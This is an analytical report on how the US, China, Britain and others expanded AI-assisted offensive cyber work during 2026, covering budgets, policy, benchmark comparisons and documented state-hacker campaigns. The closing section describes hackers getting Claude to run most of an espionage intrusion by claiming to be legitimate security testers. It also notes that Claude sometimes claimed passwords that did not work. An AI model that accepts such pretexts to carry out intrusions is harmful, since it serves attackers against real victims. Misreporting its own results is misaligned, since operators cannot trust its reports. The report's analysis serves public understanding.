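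The Pentagon sought more money for nearly everything that year, including cyberspace activities as a whole. It requested almost $20.5 billion for them, compared with about $15.1 billion in fiscal 2026, MeriTalk reported. That is a 36 percent increase, while the department's entire research request grew by 63 percent, from $210 billion to $344 billion. The two categories overlap only partly, but these figures are not evidence that officials favored hacking. The AI project makes up less than 1 percent of the cyberspace total.

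Congress has been broadly friendly to the request. The House Armed Services Committee's annual defence policy bill mirrors the ordinary part of the Pentagon's budget, according to MeriTalk, but leaves out another $350 billion that the administration wants Congress to pass separately. The bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own defence spending bill, and its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* lists the president's executive order on advanced AI among the priorities it supports. Cyber Command can spend the $138 million only if both chambers pass a spending bill that includes the money and the president signs it.

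### Contracts and computers

The agreements that the Pentagon had signed by May with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are weak evidence of a rush to buy hacking tools after Mythos. The department had been planning to replace Claude since February, so it needed other suppliers regardless of what Anthropic announced in April, and it had already signed agreements with OpenAI and Google in 2025.

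General-purpose models are also difficult to classify as weapons. Once a model runs on a classified network, a supply officer can use it to summarise a contract and a cyber operator can use it to plan an intrusion. The price of the agreement would be the same either way. Most of the Pentagon's roughly three million employees do not work on hacking, so office work probably accounts for most of the use.

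The request for computing is much larger. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reported that the Pentagon wants $4.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", which had received nothing in the two previous years. The request does not mention an offensive purpose, and it came out before NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 in June and discovered the weakness of depending on a supplier's servers. Owning the machines would reduce that dependence. All the money would have to come from the separate bill that the House committee left out of its own.

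The Air Force has the clearest example of a large programme for finding flaws in enemy systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force researchers seeking cyber warfare analysis tools to detect critical vulnerabilities* describes this research programme, REDACT, which could spend up to $999.9 million by 2030, though it may spend less. The Air Force wants "automated vulnerability discovery", help in identifying the most important points in an enemy's network, and cyber weapons that are hard to detect or stop. These aims are not mainly defensive. The programme predates Anthropic's announcement, as the first proposals were due ten weeks earlier, on 26 January 2026.

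REDACT shows how the reports could speed up offensive work without increasing any budget. Proposals for 2027 contracts were due on 1 November 2026. The companies writing them knew what Mythos and Astra could do, and could offer far more for the same price than they could have in January.

Searching for flaws has also become cheap. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, and $138 million would pay for 6,900 searches of that size. An agency would have further costs, such as secure computers and people to turn a crash into a reliable exploit, but it could still greatly increase its search for flaws with an amount too small for outsiders to notice. Budgets are therefore a poor test of the acceleration claim, since neither the $138 million nor a flat budget could prove whether the reports had an effect.

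### "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing"

Cyber Command created the post of chief AI officer in 2025, before Mythos, and Brigadier General Reid Novotny became the first to hold it that November. Ronzelle Green replaced him in September 2026. Green is a Coast Guard reserve admiral who had led research at the agency that analyses satellite images.

Green took over a scattered set of projects. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, reported that neither current nor former officials could say where the command's AI work was centred. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," said an official who was not authorized to speak on the record. Senator Jack Reed had the same question at a hearing in April, but he ran out of time and promised to send it in writing. The NSA, by contrast, has had an AI Security Center since 2023.

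A team that builds its own tool can start immediately, while a central programme may take a year to agree on requirements. But teams that do not talk to each other can build the same tool twice, and nobody may be responsible for checking that all their agents stay within the same limits. Several of Matishak's unnamed sources wanted Green to bring the work together. The fiscal 2027 request is partly at odds with that goal, since it would fund more AI task forces throughout the command.

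The shortage of experienced people may be harder to fix than the way cyber forces are organised. Wicker told the April hearing that cyber operators were working overtime and that the military was not ready to produce replacements. Reed said many of the most skilled were leaving because private companies pay better. Sutton added that operators who have finished basic training often cannot get courses on AI, cloud systems or industrial equipment when they need them. The Pentagon plans a training centre that would use courses from companies and universities rather than write its own.

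Sutton proposes to address the shortage by having AI take over routine, lower-risk tasks and moving people to specialised ones. This may well work eventually, but at first the AI has to be supervised by people who understand the job, and the command doesn't have enough of them.

### Task Force Lexington

The army has given the most detailed public account of this supervision. In April, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, with a colonel in charge of nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians, to build AI agents for its own networks. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported in October that the group had planned an entire protection team of agents, each with a role a person would normally have.

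The agents first work in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network where mistakes do no harm. People check the results, retrain the agents and gradually let them work on the army's live network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said the army loosens the restrictions as an agent improves. He said no agent had gone beyond its limits so far, but outsiders cannot check this.

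The project is mainly defensive, but two details suggest that some of the work could carry over to attack. One of the first roles the task force developed was "exploitation analyst", a title the military normally gives to people who look for ways into a target's network. Eubank also said that the restrictions draw on lessons from "attacking a network" as well as defending one. An agent that can search the army's own network for weak points has many of the skills it would need to do the same in a foreign one.

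The task force began in the same month as Anthropic's announcement, but Eubank did not connect the two. Armies rarely choose a colonel, find a dozen staff and define their work in three weeks, so planning had probably started before the announcement.

A separate army effort, Project Griffin, is to provide AI agents that defend the army's networks. More than 100 companies submitted ideas. The army narrowed them to ten and then to two, which it planned to name on 16 October. The project is one of the few public cases of new money for AI agents after April.

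### Private companies get permission to hack criminals

On 12 August, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted American companies break into the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to disrupt gangs that attack Americans from abroad. The White House published the full text, except for a classified annex, as *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

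The companies may carry out two kinds of operation. In a "cyber surveillance operation" they enter a system without its owner's permission to collect information, and try to remain undetected. In a "cyber effects operation" they manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data. The programme belongs to the National Coordination Center, which coordinates the government's homeland security task forces. One director comes from the Justice Department and the other from the Department of Homeland Security. It should work as follows:

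1. A company passes a vetting process and signs a contract with one of the two departments. The department can make it set aside at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks the contract.
2. The company gathers information about criminals from other businesses or from federal, state and local agencies, and proposes an operation.
3. Officials check that the target is a foreign criminal group and that the operation will not disrupt the work of spies, soldiers, diplomats or other investigators.
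4. If the operation affects an American or raises constitutional or international legal questions, the Justice Department reviews it and makes sure it has any court approval it needs.
5. The two directors coordinate with each other, then give the company written approval and instructions.
6. If the company discovers that it has gone beyond the approval, for example by entering a computer in the United States, it must stop and report this immediately.

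The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would count as a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

The target must not be part of a foreign government or "wholly" under its direction. Officials may assume a group meets this condition unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Some hackers work part-time for a government and also steal for themselves, and the word "wholly" appears to make them eligible targets. Their government might see an American company's attack on them as more than a police matter.

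Participation could be risky for companies. The memorandum places them under federal control so that their work complies with the main American law against hacking. But many of these intrusions remain illegal in other countries, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026). An employee who breaks into a server in another country could face arrest there. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, criticized the memorandum for lacking details that will decide whether the effort works. The directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures and must send the White House their first report by 8 February 2027.

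The president loosened the rules on attacks, but the documents give a reason other than what AI models can do, so the change is not strong evidence for the acceleration claim. The public text never mentions artificial intelligence and refers only to using "automation" to streamline the programme. Mondaq traces the programme to the National Cyber Strategy and an executive order on cybercrime, both from March 2026, a month before the Mythos announcement. It is also a law enforcement programme, and the Pentagon's only stated role is to help avoid clashes between operations.

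Speaking about Mythos in May, Lyons had raised a related idea for the military. He suggested that the Pentagon might give private companies "parts of our mission" and keep the work that only a government should do. So the new models may well make officials keener to hire private hackers, but they did not start the policy.

AI could still make the August programme much larger than its designers expected. A small company with good agents could prepare many operations at once, and the memorandum is meant to admit small companies as well as large ones. The two directors would then have to read and approve every proposal. If they use automation to approve proposals faster, they may miss the mistakes that written approval exists to catch. The rule for operations that stray also relies on the company noticing, but an agent works quickly and may damage somebody else's computer before a person notices.

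### How much is new

Most of the offensive and mixed-use projects that the public knows about were under way before April, or at least on paper:

| Development | Origin | Offensive use | Link to the April reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command's $138 million request | Before April | Partly | Very unlikely |
| Air Force's REDACT programme | Before April | Yes | None at its start |
| Agreements with other AI companies | Partly 2025 | Not stated | Weak, since the Pentagon was replacing Claude |
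| Chief AI officer at Cyber Command | 2025 | Partly | None |
| Task Force Lexington | April 2026 | Mainly defensive | Unclear |
| August memorandum | Policy from March | Yes, against criminals | None in the public text |
| NSA's use of Mythos | April 2026 | Reported, unconfirmed | Direct |
| NSA and Cyber Command task force | May 2026 | Unclear | Direct, according to unnamed sources |

Both direct links concern getting a model and making it usable on secret networks, which agencies could do in weeks with existing staff and money. New budget lines and legal authority take a year or more, so it would be surprising if the reports had produced many by December. The acceleration claim is therefore well supported for access to the models, but so far mostly unproven for slower changes.

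*AI 2027* was fairly accurate by comparison. It predicted that the Pentagon would quietly hire AI laboratories for cyber work in late 2026 and have trouble using what it bought, which is close to what officials have described. It did not predict that the department would spend the year trying to get rid of one of its best suppliers.

Classified information could change this judgement considerably, because the government has most reason to hide the programmes that would best confirm a speed-up. The NSA's detailed budget is classified, and so is the annex on how officials choose targets under the August memorandum. Unclassified figures have also become less useful. GovWin IQ's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights* noted that the Pentagon's overview for that year stopped giving dollar amounts for individual cyber priorities.

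The number of flaws the government discloses through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process may eventually provide indirect public evidence of whether the NSA is using Mythos to find hundreds of them. If it is, disclosures should rise far above the 39 of fiscal 2023, unless agencies keep a much larger share secret or obtain the flaws under agreements that exempt them from review.

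## 2026: how China, Britain and other states responded

Foreign governments could read the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, but most could not get the models. In public they responded mainly by warning about one another and paying for better defences. No government outside the United States appears to have announced an offensive programme and cited Mythos as the reason. States rarely announce such programmes, though, so this is weak evidence about what their intelligence services are doing.

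### The Chinese security minister's article

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen, whose ministry oversees China's intelligence services and secret police, was writing in the journal of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The fullest English account is Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

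Chen argued that some countries and organisations can now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, link them into a route of attack, and automate complex intrusions. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and did not discuss China's own use of AI for hacking.

A very senior Chinese official took the laboratories' claims seriously, or at least found it useful to appear to. He accepted them more readily than Western critics such as Schneier did. A ministry that fears a rival's use of such a model has probably also considered using one itself, but the article contains no evidence of that.

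Hacking was only one of six AI risks Chen listed. The first was that "hostile forces" would use AI to spread political rumours and threaten the party's ideology. He also complained about foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". This argument suits China because its companies publish the weights of many of their models, while Anthropic decides who may use Mythos.

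The day after Chen's article, the Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its guidelines on AI governance. The new version focuses on agents and robots and treats loss of control over AI as a core risk, but Martin notes that it is not legally binding.

### What the Chinese state can take from companies

Since September 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also forbids sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. It predates Mythos, but AI could make it much more valuable to the state.

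The American Vulnerabilities Equities Process starts with flaws that government agencies have found or bought, whereas the Chinese rule gives the government flaws that companies have found, usually before a patch exists. Makers normally have about 90 days to fix a flaw, so the 48-hour reporting deadline could give Chinese officials weeks to use it. In principle, if Anthropic privately warns a company about a flaw that its models found in a product the company also sells in China, the company must tell the ministry within two days. The public does not know how many of these reports reach Chinese intelligence officers or whether the officers exploit the flaws.

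China also made the first major update since 2010 to its National Defense Mobilization Law, which governs how the state turns civilian resources to military use in a crisis. The legislature's standing committee adopted the revision on 28 August, and it took effect on 1 October, according to the official notice in People's Daily, *中华人民共和国国防动员法* (2026). AzerNEWS's *China overhauls defense mobilization law as security risks evolve* reports that a new provision calls for using advanced technologies in mobilisation and developing capabilities in "emerging fields".

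Il Giornale's *Xi mette la Cina in modalità crisi* reported that the Chinese law does not list all the technologies it covers, although it adds data, software and skilled staff to the reserves that the state must prepare. Some headlines were more specific, such as the Russian news site Life.ru's *ИИ, дроны и квантовые технологии* (2026), which begins with AI, drones and quantum technology. The law also requires companies to give officials accurate information about what they have, and industries such as telecommunications to organise teams that the state could call on. In a war, the government could presumably use the law to obtain programmers, computers and AI models for hacking.

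An opinion article in Fair Observer noted that China revised the law 16 days after President Trump let private companies hack foreign criminals, and called the revision "a similar move". The timing is almost certainly a coincidence, since a law of 82 articles takes longer than 16 days to draft. The comparison is also weak because Trump's memorandum allows companies to carry out intrusions in peacetime, while the Chinese law mainly prepares for an emergency.

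China also doesn't need a mobilisation law to get help from private hackers. In December 2025, Britain sanctioned two Chinese companies and accused one of them, i-Soon, of targeting more than 80 government and business systems around the world. The UK government said that some Chinese security companies, data brokers and hackers for hire serve China's intelligence services. Britain's cyber agency judged it "almost certain" that this network supports state-linked operations.

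### A rehearsal platform and a claim to match Mythos

The most specific public evidence of a Chinese offensive programme that may involve AI is a set of leaked technical documents, which Recorded Future News reported on earlier in 2026. The documents appeared to show a state-backed training platform on which people rehearsed attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries. Martin adds that the platform might also be able to train AI to support such attacks.

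If the documents are genuine, they matter more than another tool for finding flaws would, because a realistic copy of a power grid lets operators practise attacks without alerting anyone and lets an AI agent learn from thousands of failed attempts. But armed forces rehearse many attacks they never carry out, and the word "potentially" is not evidence that anyone has trained such an agent.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, several Chinese security firms, including 360 Security Technology, have said that their models match Mythos or OpenAI's cyber models at finding flaws. No independent test appears to support these claims. The firms have the same commercial reasons to exaggerate as Anthropic does, and doing so could also please their government.

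Some people who study Chinese hacking do not think the model matters most. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the magazine that China had spent a decade improving its hacker training through investment and competitions, and now also had good domestic AI models. Tom Kellerman of the security company TrendAI thought China's advantage was mainly the scale and coordination of its spying groups, which share tools and sometimes access to victims. If so, a model somewhat worse than Mythos could still be very useful to these groups, because they already have people with the skills it lacks.

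### How long an American lead lasts

Pentagon officials have argued for moving quickly because American companies are ahead. The value of that lead depends on how soon others catch up. The best public estimates of this come from tests of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

Britain's AI Security Institute compared two of these open-weight models with older closed models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. For each open-weight model, it then found a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases. It did the same with The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that Mythos had completed in April.

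| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it tested in 2025. The last row does not quite fit that summary, because DeepSeek's model did worse on the long attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking in its time.

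AISI had earlier estimated that the length of task a model could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead could handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. This is a substantial advantage on a hard target, but the older model would still have some use.

The estimate has a more serious limit, because none of the closed models in the table is Mythos. AISI measured how far the open models trailed the frontier of November 2025 to February 2026. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than the previous trend, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make the same jump. Adding seven months to April therefore does not show that China had its own equivalent of Mythos by November.

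A better test came in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. AISI examined it with CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, and they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench here consisted of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and it measures how far a model gets with each flaw, from triggering a crash to taking control of the program.

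| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on the earlier stages and scored 32 percent overall against 24, but neither model could complete the final stage, writing exploits. The American lead in July was therefore largest in exploit writing, which was probably the most important skill because it had most worried Anthropic's researchers about Mythos.

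On the simulated network, the lead was smaller. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, and below the 22 for the April version of Mythos. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The April Mythos did so three times, but with so few attempts the difference could be luck.

The American models were also tested with their safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3 attempted whatever the testers asked, even in the version its developer hosted. For a foreign spy with an ordinary account, the gap was therefore smaller than the difference in these scores, but it may have been as large or larger for an American agency with special access, since OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench.

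Neither assessment establishes how far behind the Chinese state is. CAISI's overall estimate for Kimi K3 relied on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wide. The simulated network had no defenders. The Ministry of State Security could also have an unpublished model. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the ministry could train that model further on its own collection of exploits. Chinese companies can also narrow the gap by training on the answers of better models. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of sending Claude millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

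A lead of a few months can matter even to an intelligence service that plans in years, because a service that gets into a foreign ministry's network in that time can stay there long after its rivals catch up. Defenders have the same few months to fix their software before anyone can download similar tools. AISI emphasised this defensive use, as one would expect from an institute that advises on safety.

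The open models were also much cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A service could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs could help a great deal with a step the model manages occasionally, though not with one it can never do.

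### Warnings from Britain and its allies

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber attack and defence within months. By mid-September, reports of flaws had reached record levels, but Martin noted that nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The warning could still be right, because turning flaws into operations takes time and some victims do not know they have been hacked.

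British officials had become more worried over the previous year. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. In March 2026, a week before the Mythos announcement, it reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack, up from almost nothing 18 months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65. It also found that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 draft paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, describes these results.

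In its annual report, published on 3 November, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. The Standard's *Beijing says UK cybersecurity report 'smears' China* (2026) quotes the passage. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent. The NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that China intended to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, and considered China the best placed to do so.

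Some of the press coverage was more alarming than this. Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques* presented a forecast as fact, stating that Russia and China already use AI routinely for their geopolitical aims. Other reports conflated a judgement about China's intentions with a separate one that attackers would use AI-powered malware to hold British infrastructure to ransom by 2028. Ransomware is usually the work of criminals.

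The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the problem was old weaknesses that attackers could now exploit on a much larger scale, rather than new kinds of attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He blamed organisations for decades of "doing tech on the cheap". Новини.LIVE's *Росія та Китай посилять кібератаки за допомогою ШІ до 2028 року* adds that the centre still considered people an important part of operations that use AI. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, powerful tools would also reach inexperienced attackers.

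Horne had good reason to worry about infrastructure even without AI. In a June lecture, he said his staff had handled more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure or its suppliers in the year to May, and believed about 75 percent were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. He also wants organisations to spend more on security, and a frightening forecast helps him make that case, but that does not make the forecast wrong.

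The new British funding that the NCSC has described is for defence. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* lists £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure and across the economy. Under the Cyber Shield plan, some AI agents would attack Britain's own systems to find weak points while others defended them. As with the US Army's Task Force Lexington, some of this work could be adapted for attack, but there is no public evidence that Britain plans to use Cyber Shield that way.

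### Beijing's reply

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, rejected the British report the next day. She accused Britain of using speculation to "smear" China and of reviving old hacking accusations as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI. She also called for new rules under the United Nations, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*).

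Mao had a point about the forecast, because the centre did not publish the intelligence behind its view of China's intentions. Beijing's broader denial is much harder to believe. Guo Jiakun, another spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said in December 2025 that China opposes hacking and is the "biggest victim" of it. He was responding to the sanctions against i-Soon and the other contractor, which named companies and their alleged targets. A government can be a victim of many attacks and also carry them out, as is probably true of both the United States and China.

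Xiao Xinguang, a Chinese software expert at the security company Antiy, said that Western countries, not China, were turning advanced AI into weapons. He argued that they wanted to keep their own ability to attack while denying their targets the means of deterrence. His interview appeared in Global Times' *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, which cited the Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos offensively.

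Nobody has confirmed that report, but Chinese officials can treat what it describes as a threat anyway, and they can now quote a British newspaper rather than their own intelligence. Xiao's argument leaves out China's offensive operations, as Chen's article did.

Britain and China had agreed by January to hold private talks between security officials about hacking, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026). Their November exchange nevertheless took place in public.

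### Russia and Iran

Most official statements about AI in Russian and Iranian hacking come from those countries' opponents. The NCSC reported that Russian hackers adapt and retrain open-source models for intelligence work instead of developing their own. If so, Russia's progress depends heavily on what others publish. Each improvement in Chinese open-weight models would also help Russian services, and neither the US nor China could take back a model those services had already downloaded.

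Horne said in November that Russia was persistently trying to enter British military networks and that Iran was carrying out malicious operations around the world, including against people it considers a threat. Both countries have repeatedly denied such accusations. Horne's remarks were about hacking in general, and they do not show that either country has started a new AI programme because of Mythos or has a model nearly as good.

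There is especially little evidence about Iran. American officials have said that Iranian hackers use AI, but there seems to be no published official estimate of what Iran's services can do with AI. Because good open-weight models are available to everyone, such an estimate would depend more on the skill of Iran's operators than on its AI industry.

### Offensive plans among American allies

Several allies say openly that they carry out offensive cyber operations, but their main public commitments predate April 2026. Britain announced its National Cyber Force, a joint unit of the military and the intelligence agencies, in 2020. France published a doctrine for offensive operations in 2019. In May 2025 Japan passed a law allowing its police and armed forces to enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. India released a declassified doctrine for military cyber operations that August.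 Israel publishes very little about its own.

None of these countries is known to have announced a plan to use models like Mythos for attack, though they may well be working on one in secret. The United States and its allies also share software flaws and intelligence, so an ally could benefit from the NSA's use of Mythos without having the model. Xiao claimed that a few British politicians and agencies support Washington's plan to let private companies attack on a government's behalf, but the Global Times article does not name them.

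### What allies lose if Washington cuts them off

When the new US export controls arrived in June, Anthropic could not separate foreigners from its other users, so it turned off its most advanced models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that allied governments had no warning and no contract that protected them. International customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, but access to the specialised one remained limited to approved American institutions and certain trusted partners. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

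A defence ministry that loses access can no longer use the best available tool to find flaws in its own software, while its enemies may have something similar. This matters most for programs that only that ministry uses. For common products such as Windows or Firefox, the ministry still benefits when an American company finds a flaw with Mythos, because everyone gets the patch. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic mistakes such as leaving machines unpatched still account for most successful intrusions.

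Some have compared access to AI for cyber operations with access to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia restored GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. A promise of access, even from an ally, may therefore not stop countries from building an alternative.

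AI is harder to duplicate than satellite navigation because a frontier model can fall behind within months, while a navigation satellite remains useful for years. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that can barely afford a leading model today would need to spend 4 to 12 times as much in two years. The United States and China also control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such systems, so almost no other state can realistically plan to keep up with them.

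More modest kinds of independence are realistic. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, share the cost with neighbours, keep skilled people, and continue to invest in ordinary security. Guarantees are the least certain of these, because a future president could break them, and the government that issued the June order had the legal power to do so. Sharing the cost through joint projects would require several governments to agree on who may use the model, including whether any of them may use it for attack.

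Running an open-weight model is the cheapest option. AISI's results suggest that it could give a government hacking ability similar to that of the best closed models from a few months earlier, at a lower cost per run. The largest models, such as Kimi K3 with its 2.8 trillion parameters, still need expensive hardware, but buying computers to run a finished model costs far less than training a new one every year.

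The best open-weight models come from China, so a Western ministry would have to check one for hidden weaknesses before letting it examine secret systems, and nobody knows how to do that with complete confidence. The ministry would also come to depend on Beijing instead of Washington. China could not switch off a copy the ministry already had, but it could stop its companies from publishing the next version, perhaps after somebody used a Chinese model to attack China.

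## November 2025 to December 2026: AI in attacks by state hackers

On 13 November 2025, almost five months before it announced Mythos, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign, and blamed the Chinese state. By autumn 2026 several security companies had caught Chinese-linked groups using AI agents. In the cases the companies described, the intruders relied mostly on stolen passwords and flaws that already had patches, not on zero-days.

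### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign that it attributed with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It named the group GTG-1002 in its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

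The hackers told Claude they were testing security for legitimate clients, and connected it to hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The hackers chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from studying a network to breaking into it.

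The percentage measures the amount of labour, not its importance. A program that guesses passwords can also do most of the labour in an attack. People still made the decisions that required authority or knowledge of the target, and they had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

Security researchers questioned the account. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other companies search for the same hackers. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per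 second. It never explained publicly how it knew the hackers worked for China.

Later cases have made the description of Claude's work more believable, because other companies have recovered records of agents operating in much the same way. Those cases provide no evidence of who was behind this campaign. If Anthropic identified the attackers correctly, a Chinese service was already using a commercial model to carry out most of an intrusion seven months before the Mythos announcement.

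### Two undergraduates and several zero-days

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that another Chinese-speaking group had used Claude for an "autonomous vulnerability research program". According to Martin, the group found several zero-days in a major security product, and Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Flaws in security products are especially useful to intruders because this software usually has wide access to every machine it protects.

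Martin's account mentions no link to the Chinese state. Students who find a zero-day might sell it, enter it in a competition or report it to the product's maker. If they report it to the maker, China's 48-hour reporting rule could bring it to a ministry. None of this shows that anyone in government directed the work or received the flaws.

The case is better evidence of how much skill it now takes to find such flaws than of what governments are doing. Finding flaws in a major security product used to require experienced specialists. If two undergraduates can now do it with a commercial model, a state service with trained staff presumably can too. A sophisticated zero-day also becomes weaker evidence that a state was behind an attack.

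### What Google saw

Google publishes some of the broadest evidence on how hackers use AI. It can see people misusing its Gemini models, its subsidiary Mandiant investigates breaches for clients, and its analysts track hackers' servers. It reports every few months, so readers can compare its findings over time.

Eight days before Anthropic's disclosure in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that malware in real operations had used AI to change its behaviour during attacks. The next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), mostly described hackers using AI to research targets, write deceptive messages and develop malware faster. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had probably used AI to build a zero-day exploit, which they planned to use on a wide scale. Google said its early discovery "may have prevented" that.

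Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that by September Google still had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. The Chinese cases it described were largely experiments. One espionage group used Gemini to design an automated attack system, but Google found only attempts to build it and disabled the associated accounts and other assets. Another group tried models from several American companies for writing exploits and deceptive emails. SiliconANGLE reported that Google also suspected a third group, UNC6508, of running open-weight models on its victims' cloud computers. This makes the victims pay for the computing and prevents AI companies from seeing the hackers' prompts.

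Google's evidence on Iran was about a group it calls CALANQUE ION, also known as APT42, which is probably affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards. The group used language models to research people and write messages to deceive them. By September it was also using the models to develop attack infrastructure and to study software licensing, hoping to get past companies' defences, according to the Israeli news site ynet. In November it was still using AI mainly for research and deception. The published accounts do not mention an Iranian zero-day found with AI.

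North Korean hackers have both used AI tools and attacked them. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes a suspected North Korean group that tampered with the settings of a coding assistant at cryptocurrency companies so that opening the assistant downloaded malware.

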